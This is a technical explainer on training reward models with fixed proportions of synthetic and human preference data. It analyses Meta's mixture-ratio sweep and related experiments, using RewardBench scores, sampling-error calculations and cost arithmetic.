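# Mixing synthetic and human preference data in fixed proportions to train reward models

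## What does it mean to mix human and synthetic preference data in a fixed proportion?

A reward model scores answers, or picks the better of two, as a stand-in for human preference. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model produces answers and an optimiser adjusts it towards those that score well. The reward model learns from comparisons, each made up of a question, two answers and a label marking the better one. In the early years of RLHF, people supplied these labels. Language models now supply many of them at a small fraction of the price, and a developer who has both kinds must decide how much of each to train on.

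The mixture ratio is the proportion of synthetic to human data in training, so 5:1 means five parts synthetic to one part human. Outsiders don't know what ratios the leading companies use, and Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, calls the balance in the latest models unknown. The available evidence therefore comes from published experiments, which do not all define the ratio the same way.

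### Preference pairs and the loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks one answer as preferred. Annotators often give more detail than this. Some interfaces ask them to use an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, and some ask them to rate each answer separately. The developer then reduces these responses to a single preferred answer. HelpSteer2, Nvidia's dataset of about 10,000 human-annotated examples, has five ratings per answer. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, converts these ratings into a preference using a weighted sum that gives correctness the most weight and penalizes verbosity.

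The preferred answer only has to be better than the one it is paired with. Lambert points out that a model can learn from two solutions to a maths problem even when both are wrong. People also disagree about which answer is better. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the maximum accuracy on some older human preference test sets at 60 to 70% because the annotators disagree with one another.

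Most reward models that output a score train on the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from two statisticians who published the underlying model in 1952. It rests on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, y₊ for the preferred answer and y₋ for the other. Then

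P(y₊ beats y₋) = σ(d), where d = r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

loss = −log σ(d)

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 2.0 and the other 1.0. The difference is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the label is reversed and the scores stay the same, the difference becomes −1, the probability 0.27, and the loss 1.31. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the probability or the loss, because both depend only on the difference.

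The slope of the loss matters more for mixing than its value. The slope is σ(d) − 1, which is −0.27 in the first case and −0.73 in the second, so a pair whose label contradicts the model's current ranking moves the scores almost three times as much as a pair whose label agrees with it. This larger update corrects the model if the label is right, but moves the scores in the wrong direction if the label is wrong.

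### Scoring models and judges

A scoring reward model takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a number. Engineers usually build one by giving a language model a final layer with a single output. A judge takes a prompt and two answers, writes a comparison in ordinary language, and then picks the better answer. It can serve as a pairwise reward model because many training methods need only the winner of each pair.

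Wang and colleagues trained their judge by raising the probability of an example judgement word by word, as in ordinary language-model training. Judges of this sort do not train on the Bradley-Terry loss, and they need a written judgement for every pair as well as a label. Wang and colleagues sampled 15 judgements per pair from a model, threw out those whose verdict disagreed with the label, and kept one of the rest at random. If all 15 disagreed, they dropped the pair. They did the same for HelpSteer2, so "human data" for their judge means human labels with machine-written reasoning attached. Because some pairs are dropped, fewer human pairs may reach training than the dataset contains.

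The order of the answers can also affect a judge's choice. Meta's starting model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, picked the better answer in 65.5% of HelpSteer2 validation pairs, averaged over both orders, but it was correct in both orders for only 56.5% of pairs. Order can't affect a scoring model, because it scores each answer separately.

One rough comparison of the two designs uses the same human data. A judge that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 scored 85.6 on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Nvidia's scoring model, trained on the same dataset from a Llama 3 model of the same size, scored 88.8. Different teams trained the two models, so they differ in more than design. Still, the 3.2-point gap is larger than the full spread between ratios in Meta's sweep, and a ratio that suits a judge needs new evidence before anyone uses it for a scoring model.

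### How a language model makes preference data

In the simpler method, a developer asks a language model which of two existing answers is better, without changing them. This is known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). According to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the earliest documented use of RLAIF at scale. Its labelling model receives a prompt, two answers and some written principles, and picks the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely.

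In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) collected 32 verdicts per pair from a labelling model, shuffling the order of the answers, and used the majority verdict as the label. On helpfulness questions, an average of 91.9% of the votes agreed with the majority. This shows that the verdicts were consistent, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong. If a labelling model favours long answers, that bias will affect most of the 32 votes, and taking the majority will preserve the error.

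The alternative is to choose the label first and then write answers to fit it. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask a model for one answer, decide whether the second should be better or worse, and then instruct the model to improve or corrupt the first answer on named points such as accuracy or coverage. An older method, RLCD, produces the two answers from contrasting prompts. Wang and colleagues have a language model rewrite the user's instruction into a similar but different one and answer the rewritten version as well as it can. They use this answer as the rejected one for the original instruction, since it is competent but answers the wrong question. The trained judge scored 83.8 on RewardBench with this method, against 80.7 when they simply asked the model for a bad answer.

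Each approach has its own cost, and Shen and colleagues put both on one scale. For any example, let

β = (probability of the example in the synthetic data) / (probability of the example in clean human data)

Training on synthetic data is then the same as training on human data with each example reweighted by β, and the closer β is to 1, the smaller the distortion. If a model labels existing answers, β becomes very large wherever the label is wrong, because people would almost never have given that label. If a model instead writes an answer to fit a given label, the label is more likely to be right, but β departs from 1 for answers that a model would rarely write unprompted. Writing answers to fit labels is better when the improvement in the labels outweighs the shift in the answers.

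Shen and colleagues describe model labels as noisier than human ones. Lambert's rule of thumb sounds like the reverse, since it treats human data as high-noise and low-bias and synthetic preference data as low-noise and high-bias. Much of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "noise". Shen and colleagues count every departure from the true label as noise, whereas Lambert treats a model's systematic errors separately, as bias. His distinction is more useful for mixing because scattered errors tend to cancel as pairs accumulate, while adding more synthetic pairs does not reduce an error that runs through the whole synthetic set.

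Datasets also differ in how much of a "synthetic" pair is machine-made. Meta's synthetic pairs have machine-written answers and a label known by design, but the prompts came from real users. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to relabel prompts and answers that people had already labelled, so its two sources differ only in the label. Some datasets contain pairs that are hard to classify as either human or synthetic. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) draws on a collection of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated, in which human supervision guides the language models that do most of the judging.

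### What the ratio measures

A developer with 10,000 human pairs and 50,000 synthetic pairs has a synthetic-to-human ratio of 5:1 by count. Counts are the easiest to report, but one has to check what is being counted. *EnGRICH* (2026) reports a ratio of 1:4 for its 60,000 training pairs. That ratio compares 12,000 pairs with human-derived critiques to 48,000 with only a preference label, and it doesn't show who chose the labels.

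A ratio can also refer to the loss. Driss and colleagues write the training loss in its general form as a weighted sum, Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and wᵢ its weight. Pooling, which means putting all examples together with equal weight, sets every wᵢ to 1, and the synthetic pairs then make up 83% of the sum. The developer can instead fix a source weight α for the synthetic data, whatever their number:

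L = α × (mean loss on synthetic pairs) + (1 − α) × (mean loss on human pairs)

With α at one half, each human pair counts five times as much as each synthetic pair. Drawing half of every training batch from each source has the same effect on average, but the model then trains on each human pair five times for every pass through the synthetic set.

The choice between pooling the data and weighting the sources equally has its clearest effect where the sources disagree. Suppose that comparisons between a long answer and an equally accurate short one make up the same share of both sets, and that people always prefer the short answer while the labelling model always prefers the long one. If the data are pooled at five synthetic pairs to one human pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model gives the long answer a 5 in 6 chance of winning, a score advantage of about 1.6. If the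 same pairs are weighted so that each source counts equally, the opposing preferences cancel and the two answers tie.

Wang and colleagues trained judges on five mixtures of synthetic data and HelpSteer2. They label each mixture by its ratio of synthetic data to HelpSteer2, but their text also refers to "data mixing weights", which could mean counts of examples or weights on each source.

Money gives yet another ratio. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 of annotator labour for a human pair and about one cent of computing for a synthetic helpfulness pair. At those prices the 10,000 human pairs cost $13,000 and the 50,000 synthetic pairs $510, so a dataset that is 83% synthetic by count is 96% human by expenditure. To convert one into the other:

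synthetic pairs per human pair = (synthetic budget / human budget) × (price of a human pair / price of a synthetic pair)

If a human preference pair costs roughly 130 times as much as a synthetic one, a budget that gives 90% to human annotation still buys 14.4 synthetic pairs for every human pair. The counts come near parity only when human annotation gets 99% of the budget. Lambert puts the 2026 price of human preference data at about $1 or more apiece, sometimes above $10, so the dollar ratio for the same training run can change with the supplier. Banerjee and colleagues trained chat models directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, so their results are indirect evidence about reward models, but their arithmetic applies to any preference data.

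Several quite different training runs can start from the same stock of pairs and the same prices:

| Training run | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs | Synthetic share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | 10,000 | 50,000 | 83% |
| Use everything, with equal source weights | 10,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| Discard synthetic pairs until the counts are 1:1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Hold the total at 10,000, with counts at 5:1 | 1,667 | 8,333 | 83% |
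| Spend the same $13,510 half and half, then pool | 5,196 | about 662,000 | 99% |

Two of these runs have a 5:1 ratio by count, but one has six times as many human pairs as the other. Three of the runs could be called "1:1", though their synthetic share ranges from 50% to 99%.

### Adding pairs and replacing them

Even for the pooled run in the top row, what a developer learns depends on the baseline. Comparing it with a run on the 10,000 human pairs alone shows the effect of adding synthetic pairs to a fixed human set. Any gain may then come from having more data of any kind, or from longer training, since one pass through 60,000 pairs takes six times as many updates as one pass through 10,000 at the same batch size. Comparing it with a run on 60,000 human pairs shows the effect of replacing five-sixths of the human pairs with synthetic ones. Synthetic data can easily look good in the first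 comparison and poor in the second.

Driss and colleagues built one of their mixtures for the second kind of comparison. Their full human set has about 155,000 pairs, and the mixture combines 45,000 of those with 110,000 others labeled by Gemini. This keeps the total unchanged, with about 2.4 synthetic labels for each human one. Because the prompts and answers come from the same pool, a difference between the two runs is probably due to the labels. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (2024) studies addition, where the number of real examples is fixed and a growing number of substitutes is added from a distribution that may be quite unlike the real one. If the two are simply pooled and the substitutes vastly outnumber the real examples, the model is about as good as one trained on substitutes alone. The paper therefore gives the substitutes an adjustable weight.

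### In-distribution for which part?

Machine-learning researchers call a test in-distribution if its examples are drawn in the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they are not. When the training data is mixed, they also have to specify which source they mean, because a test can resemble one source closely and the other hardly at all. The resemblance can be in the prompts, the answers, or the judgements of which answer is right.

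HelpSteer2's validation split, for example, is in-distribution for the human part of Meta's mixture but far from the synthetic part, where the prompts come from another collection, the rejected answers respond to the wrong question, and no person rated anything. A held-out set of synthetic pairs is in-distribution for the synthetic part and far from the human part. Wang and colleagues used both, along with safety and coding pairs that they called out-of-distribution. The coding prompts came from WildChat, the same collection of user conversations as the reasoning prompts in the training set, so the change is one of topic, which is milder than a change in who or what decides the label.

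Driss and colleagues draw a cleaner contrast between tests inside and outside the training distribution. Their "Expert" test uses specialised prompts from Arena, a public site where users compare models. Their training pairs also came from Arena, so this test covers a niche within the human part of the training distribution. Their "STEM" test uses science, maths and coding pairs from other datasets, labelled by qualified annotators or automatic correctness checks, and falls outside both the human and synthetic parts.

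The target distribution is the kind of prompts, answers and judgements on which a developer needs the reward model to be right. It may match one of the sources or neither. Raw accuracy doesn't reliably show how similar a test is to the training data, because some tests are harder or have less consistent labels. After five rounds of training on synthetic pairs alone, Meta's judge reached 71.0% on HelpSteer2's validation split and 88.3 on RewardBench, and neither test was drawn in the same way as the judge's training data.

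### RewardBench

Much of the evidence on mixture ratios consists of scores on RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer. A scoring model is correct if it scores the chosen answer higher, and a judge is correct if it picks that answer, so random guessing yields 50%. The items fall into four categories of very unequal size.

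| Category | Pairs | What the model has to do | Weight of one pair in the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Tell a good conversational answer from a weaker one | 0.070 points |
| Chat Hard | 456 | See through trick questions and subtle departures from the instruction | 0.055 points |
| Safety | 740 | Prefer refusals of dangerous requests, and answers to harmless ones that look dangerous | 0.034 points |
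| Reasoning | 1,431 | Prefer correct maths and code to faulty versions | 0.028 points (maths), 0.013 points (code) |

The overall score is the plain average of the four category scores. Within Reasoning, maths and code count equally, although there are more than twice as many code pairs. Older overall scores also include a fifth part, Prior Sets, which is made from the test sets of earlier preference datasets and counts at half weight. Meta's paper repeatedly quotes a score of 75.4 for its starting model. That score includes Prior Sets, but the scores of the models Meta trained are plain averages of the four categories. Without Prior Sets, the starting model scores 76.1, and the improvement to 88.3 shrinks from 12.9 points to 12.3.

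Scores also do not carry over to the successor benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It uses new human prompts and harder items, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average.

The averaging can also hide a loss. If, after a change of ratio, the reward model gets ten more Chat pairs right and fifty more code pairs wrong, it makes forty more errors in total, but its overall score rises slightly.

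## What happened when Meta varied the ratio?

In August 2024, Wang and colleagues at Meta trained seven judges from the same starting model. They trained one only on synthetic pairs, one only on human pairs, and five on mixtures of the two. On RewardBench, the two best judges trained on mixtures both scored 85.8, although one mixture was two-thirds human and the other five-sixths synthetic. The judge trained only on human pairs scored 85.6.

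The sweep was a side experiment in a paper whose main aim was to train a good judge without human preference labels. It takes up one paragraph and one table, and the conclusion is that performance held up across the ratios, with "slight improvements on overall accuracy".

### Making the synthetic pairs

Wang and colleagues used the language model Mixtral 22Bx8 Instruct to sort the WildChat prompts into categories such as coding, creative writing and reasoning. They kept 20,582 reasoning prompts because they expected these to be hard. For each one, they used Mixtral's response as the preferred answer and its response to an altered version of the prompt as the rejected answer.

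No person checked that the rejected answer was worse. In a training example from Wang and colleagues' appendix, it barely is. The user asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. One answer gives the percentage difference as about 35%. The other gives the percentage increase from 12,000 to 16,200, also about 35%, with the same working. The written judgement identifies no error in either answer, and the two score equally on four of five criteria. The first is chosen for its more specific wording, so this pair trains the judge to justify a preference between nearly equivalent answers.

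The filter on judgements removes few pairs of this kind. A pair stays in the training set if any one of 15 sampled judgements agrees with its label. If q is the chance that a single judgement agrees, then

P(pair dropped) = (1 − q)^15

When the two answers are equally good and the judging model picks at random, q is 0.5 and the filter drops about one pair in 33,000. Even when the model disagrees with the label four times out of five, the filter drops only 3.5% of such pairs. The filter ensures that every written argument ends at the intended answer, but it rarely removes a pair unless the judging model almost always disagrees with the label.

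Mixtral generated the answers and also the judgements for the first round of training. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the two answers, balanced the data so that the winning answer came first half the time, and fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct for at most two passes through the data.

### The human pairs

The human data in the mixture was the training split of Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). The full dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each, and about 10,150 of the prompts (95%) are for training. Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Nvidia discarded the roughly 10% of samples on which the raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. It also tried to filter out prompts containing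 code, because the raters had no expertise in it.

Meta's weighted sum for turning the five ratings into one preference was:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

With these weights, one extra point of verbosity cancels half a point of correctness. The conversion discards how far apart the two answers were. Nvidia's scoring models learned to predict all five ratings, and Wang, Dong and colleagues credit part of the models' accuracy to that extra information. Meta's sweep therefore tests the human data with some of its information removed.

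HelpSteer2 is also much better than the older human datasets, at least on RewardBench. Nvidia trained scoring models from the same Llama 3 70B base on four datasets. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8, compared with 79.1 for Open Assistant, 73.9 for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 66.1 for the original HelpSteer. That spread of almost 23 points is about nine times the spread across Meta's ratios. A sweep using one of the weaker datasets could easily have favoured a different mixture.

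### The seven scores

Here are the RewardBench results, ordered by how much of the mixture was synthetic:

| Synthetic:human | Synthetic share | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:1 | 0% | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| 1:5 | 17% | 84.7 | 97.5 | 68.1 | 88.9 | 84.4 |
| 1:2 | 33% | 85.8 | 97.2 | 71.1 | 89.1 | 85.7 |
| 1:1 | 50% | 84.2 | 97.2 | 68.1 | 88.1 | 83.6 |
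| 2:1 | 67% | 83.3 | 97.2 | 68.9 | 84.7 | 82.3 |
| 5:1 | 83% | 85.8 | 97.2 | 72.6 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| 1:0 | 100% | 83.5 | 97.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |

The overall score changes direction four times as the synthetic share rises. If there were one best ratio and scores fell smoothly on either side of it, the score would rise to a single peak and then decline. The lowest score, 83.3 at 2:1, is next to one of the two highest, and the 2.5-point difference between them is the full range of the table. It is hard to see why a judge would get worse as the synthetic share goes from a third to two-thirds, recover completely at five-sixths, and get worse again when the last human pairs are removed.

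The category scores follow a slightly clearer pattern. Chat scores vary by only 0.6 points, or two pairs out of 358. Human data alone beats synthetic data alone by 4.6 points on Safety and 5.1 on Reasoning, and all five mixtures fall between the two on Reasoning. The human data's lead on Reasoning is surprising because half of that score comes from code, which Nvidia had tried to keep out of HelpSteer2.

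The near-tie at the top also obscures a trade-off between categories. Compared with human data alone, the 5:1 mixture gets about twelve more Chat Hard pairs right but loses 0.8 points on Safety and 1.4 on Reasoning. On these results, a developer who wanted a reward model for maths and code would choose human data alone.

### Sampling error on RewardBench

RewardBench contains 2,985 pairs, and a different 2,985 of the same kind would have produced somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population and estimates how far a score would move from one sample to another. For a category with n pairs and accuracy p, the standard error is

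SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The overall score is the average of four categories, so its standard error is

SE(overall) = ¼ × √(SE(Chat)² + SE(Chat Hard)² + SE(Safety)² + SE(Reasoning)²)

The table below shows the numbers for the 5:1 mixture. The Reasoning row accounts for the equal weighting of maths and code and assumes the same accuracy on both.

| Category | Accuracy | Pairs | Standard error | Share of the overall variance |
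|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2 | 358 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 72.6 | 456 | 2.1 | 58% |
| Safety | 88.0 | 740 | 1.2 | 19% |
| Reasoning | 85.3 | 1,431 | 1.0 | 13% |
| Overall | 85.8 | 2,985 | 0.7 | |

Chat Hard has 15% of the pairs but accounts for more than half of the variance, because it is small and the judge is often wrong on it. It is also the category where the 5:1 mixture stands out.

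The formula treats every pair as independent, but the 984 code pairs come from 164 problems, each in six programming languages, and a judge that misses a bug in the Python version will probably miss it in the Java version too. Miller found that this kind of clustering can make the true standard error three times the simple one on a reading-comprehension benchmark. Here, even if the judge always got all six versions of a problem right or all six wrong, the overall standard error would rise only from 0.69 to 0.76.

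If the errors in two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference between the scores is √(0.69² + 0.69²), or about 1 point, and a 95% margin is about 1.9 points either way. The best mixtures' 0.2-point lead over human data alone is far inside that margin, and their 1.6-point lead over the 1:1 mixture is also inside it. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, a gap of two points on a few thousand items is often just noise.

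Treating the errors as independent is too cautious, though, because all seven judges faced the same pairs. They also started from the same model and probably found many of the same pairs difficult. Some of the luck in the choice of items is therefore common to all of them and cancels in a comparison. Miller gives the adjustment, where ρ is the correlation between the two judges' item scores:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B))

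If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error of a difference falls to 0.7 points and the margin of error to about 1.35. The lead over human data alone is still negligible, but a gap of 2.5 points becomes hard to explain by the choice of items. Wang and colleagues give no item-level results for the sweep, so outsiders can't calculate the actual correlation.

### Picking the best of seven

Seven judges make 21 possible pairs, so a large gap between at least one pair is not very surprising. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested every pair at the usual 5% level. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19% of the simulations. He also compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly in an ordinary test,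 and three still did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The simplest such correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 21 comparisons, a gap has to reach about 3 standard errors. Meta's largest gap, between the 2:1 mixture and either 5:1 or 1:2, is 2.6 standard errors if the errors are independent and 3.6 if their correlation is 0.5, so it reaches the threshold only under the second assumption.

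Suppose all seven judges were equally good, with a true score of 84.7, the average of the seven. With independent errors of 0.69 points, the highest of the seven scores would average about 85.6 and the lowest about 83.8. Meta's actual highest and lowest scores were 85.8 and 83.3, and a spread that wide would occur by chance roughly one time in seven. Nearly all of the best ratios' apparent advantage is therefore what we would expect from picking the top score among seven equally good judges.

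### One training run per ratio

None of these calculations accounts for random variation between training runs. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples. The same recipe and data produce a slightly different model when the seed changes. Wang and colleagues list a single seed for their training, and they appear to have trained each mixture once.

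*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeat runs in which only the seed changed, and the scores varied about twice as much as sampling error on the 1,000-item benchmark would predict. Those runs used a lighter form of fine-tuning on a different task, so the factor of two may not apply to a 70-billion-parameter judge. A smaller effect would be enough to explain the spread in Meta's table. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between item scores, a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.8 points is enough for seven equally good recipes to span 2.5 points on average.

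The order of the answers also adds some noise. Wang and colleagues tested their final judge on RewardBench with five random orderings and got scores from 88.3 to 88.9, so reshuffling the answers alone could reverse a 0.2-point lead. The judge scored 85.5 when the better answer always came first and 91.1 when it always came second. Wang and colleagues recommend averaging these two scores but do not report which ordering they used for the sweep.

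Another clue about repeatability comes from the paper's three scores for judges after one round of training on synthetic reasoning pairs alone: 83.5 in the sweep, 83.8 in a comparison of ways to write bad answers, and 83.9 in the main results. These scores differ by at most 0.4 points, but the category scores vary more. The 83.9 judge is 1.6 points worse than the 83.5 judge on Chat Hard and 1.5 points better on Safety.

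It isn't clear how closely the three setups match. The judge that scored 83.9 was trained on Mixtral's answers and judgements. According to its caption, the sweep used synthetic data from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. But in an appendix, where Wang and colleagues had Llama write both the answers and the judgements, the judge scored only 81.4. Either the caption is wrong, or two judges trained on Llama's output differ by 2.1 points for a reason the paper doesn't give. The second possibility would be a problem, because 2.1 points is most of the range of scores in the sweep.

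The same appendix suggests that the choice of model to write the judgements mattered more than the ratio. When Wang and colleagues kept Mixtral's answers but had Llama write the judgements, the score fell from 83.9 to 80.0, a larger change than any they got by varying the ratio.

### What did 5:1 mean?

Wang and colleagues do not report how many examples went into each mixture, and their ratio could refer to either example counts or loss weights. A developer would therefore not know how to copy the 5:1 mixture.

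The 5:1 mixture can't have matched all 10,150 human pairs with distinct synthetic pairs, because that would take more than 50,000 synthetic pairs and there were only 20,582 prompts with one pair each. If 5:1 is a ratio of distinct pairs, the mixture contained at most about 4,100 human pairs, or 40% of HelpSteer2. If it contained all of HelpSteer2, Meta must have repeated synthetic pairs or given them more weight. Only the first case would lower a developer's labelling bill, since the top score would take fewer than half the human labels.

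The total amount of data may also have changed with the ratio. If Meta used as many distinct pairs as each ratio allowed, the 1:5 mixture had about 12,000 pairs and the 2:1 mixture about 30,000. With a limit of two passes through the data, a model could have trained on the larger mixture for two and a half times as many steps. If Meta held the total fixed, it replaced human pairs with synthetic ones at every ratio above 0:1. Unless we know which Meta did, we can't use the table to separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of dataset size.

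Pooling all the data would have given a ratio of about 2:1, the mixture that scored lowest. But each score comes from a single run, so this result is weak evidence against pooling. Meta may also have selected checkpoints differently for the mixtures and the two single-source judges, because the procedure it describes for the mixtures uses validation pairs from several sources.

### Repeating the training made more difference

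All seven judges in the sweep had only one round of training, while the main experiment had five. After each round, Wang and colleagues used the newly trained judge to write new judgements, filtered them against the labels as before, and fine-tuned the original Llama model again. A better judge reaches the intended verdict on more pairs, so more pairs pass the filter and the training set can grow.

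They ran the same loop on HelpSteer2. In a third version they trained a judge on HelpSteer2 first and had it write the judgements for the synthetic pairs. RewardBench scores after each round were:

| Round | Synthetic pairs | HelpSteer2 pairs | Synthetic pairs, starting with judgements from a HelpSteer2-trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.9 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 86.6 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 87.0 | – |
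| 4 | 87.7 | 87.0 | – |
| 5 | 88.3 | – | – |

On synthetic pairs alone, the repetition added 4.4 points, while the best and worst ratios differed by 2.5 points. The gain is more than four standard errors even if the errors are treated as independent, and the score rose in every round, which is much more convincing than the zigzag in the sweep. The individual steps after the third round are within the noise. Almost all of the improvement came from Chat Hard, where accuracy rose from 69.0 to 84.2. Reasoning fell slightly, from 82.6 to 81.0.

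Human data also went from leading synthetic data by 1.7 points after one round to trailing it by 0.5 after three. Both gaps are too small to be sure of, but synthetic data clearly benefited more from repeated rounds, gaining 3.8 points over four rounds while human data gained 1.4. The ratio that looks best after one round may therefore not be the best after several, and Meta did not repeat the sweep with later rounds.

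The third column shows a different way to combine the sources, which uses the human labels to improve the model that explains the synthetic labels but leaves them out of the final training set. The resulting judge scores 87.0, which is 1.2 points above the best mixture. However, it had an extra round of training, so the fairer comparison is with the second-round scores of 86.0 and 86.3. A lead of 0.7 to 1.0 points is suggestive at most. Wang and colleagues concluded that starting from labelled data did not clearly beat starting without it.

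### EvalPlanner and J1

Meta's next two judges used no human preference labels. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced EvalPlanner in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. It writes a plan for evaluating two answers, carries it out step by step and then gives a verdict. Its training data included 17,588 of the WildChat pairs from *Self-Taught Evaluators* and 4,141 pairs of maths solutions in which only the preferred solution reached the correct final answer.

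Meta also changed the training method. The earlier judge learned only from successful judgements, while EvalPlanner learned from both successful and failed ones. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the good output of a pair and less likely to produce the bad one. EvalPlanner scored 93.9 on RewardBench.

Part of the improvement over 88.3 comes from a stronger starting model. EvalPlanner began from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scores 84.0 before any training as a judge, while the Llama 3 model in the 2024 experiment scores 76.1 on the same four categories. EvalPlanner eliminated 62% of its starting model's errors and the earlier method eliminated 51%, so by this measure the two recipes are closer than they look from their scores alone.

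More synthetic data barely raised EvalPlanner's score unless the training was split into rounds. EvalPlanner scored 92.3 after one round of DPO on 5,000 pairs and 92.5 after one round on all 22,000. Dividing the same 22,000 pairs between two rounds raised the score to 93.9. In the second round, the model trained in the first round generated the judgements. In the earlier experiment, fresh judgements from a better judge also raised the score without any new human labels.

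*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge on the same 22,000 pairs with reinforcement learning. The judge received a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise, and it learned on its own what to write before the verdict. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 93.3 on RewardBench. Whitehouse and colleagues also used overall RewardBench accuracy to select their model, so the score is probably slightly inflated.

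These results show that a judge can score above 93 on RewardBench without human preference labels, but other developers reached the same level with them. NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* reports 94.1 for a 70-billion-parameter scoring model whose only preference data was the human-labelled HelpSteer2. Skywork, a Chinese developer, trained a judge of the same size on both human and synthetic data and reported 93.3 in September 2024. The standard error of a difference between such scores is about 0.7 points, so synthetic data, human data and a mixture of the two performed about equally well. The models also differ in design and training, so this is weak evidence about ratios, but it does not suggest that a high RewardBench score requires a mixture.

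Training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as a judge raised its RewardBench score by about eight points but barely changed how often it agreed with ordinary users. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested the judges on about 10,200 pairs that Arena's users had labelled. Before any training as a judge, the Llama model agreed with the users 65.9% of the time. J1, which was trained from it, agreed 66.3% of the time, and a second version of EvalPlanner, also trained from it, agreed 65.6% of the time.

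## Do other experiments find a best ratio?

Other experiments have not found a best ratio that holds across datasets. When researchers added machine-labelled pairs to a human set, the best amount ranged from none to about 17 for every human pair. At a roughly equal mix, synthetic data raised accuracy in some of Google's tests and lowered it in others, depending on how Google had made the synthetic pairs.

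Most of these experiments keep the human pairs and add synthetic ones, so the total grows with the ratio. One fixes the budget in dollars instead, and two replace labels within a set of roughly constant size.

### Opposite results at a similar ratio

In 2024, Shen and colleagues at Google trained four small reward models on real data alone, on synthetic data alone and on a mixture of the two. They used the PaLM 2-L language model to make the synthetic pairs with four methods. RLAIF labels existing answers, RLCD and RMBoost generate answers to fit a label, and West-of-N pairs the best and worst answers from a large pool.

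One of their datasets, QA Feedback, contains human comparisons of long answers to factual questions. A reward model built on Gemini-Nano-1 scored 63.67% on it after training on the human data alone. Mixing in RLAIF pairs lowered the score to 61.33%, while mixing in RMBoost pairs instead raised it to 67.97%.

The table shows how many points each kind of synthetic data added or removed, compared with human data alone. TL;DR is a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

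| Dataset | Reward model | Human data alone | + RLAIF | + West-of-N | + RLCD | + RMBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA Feedback | Gemini-Nano-1 | 63.67 | −2.3 | −2.7 | +0.4 | +4.3 |
| QA Feedback | Gemini-Nano-2 | 67.58 | −2.3 | −2.0 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| QA Feedback | PaLM 2-XXS | 70.31 | −6.3 | −3.1 | 0.0 | +4.7 |
| TL;DR | Gemini-Nano-1 | 74.61 | −0.8 | +0.4 | +2.0 | +2.7 |
| TL;DR | Gemini-Nano-2 | 80.47 | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +2.3 |
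| TL;DR | PaLM 2-XXS | 71.48 | −1.2 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +1.2 |

Every RLAIF mixture did worse than human data alone, while every RMBoost mixture did better. Yet in all six rows, each kind of synthetic data scored below human data when used by itself. A weaker source can therefore still improve a mixture.

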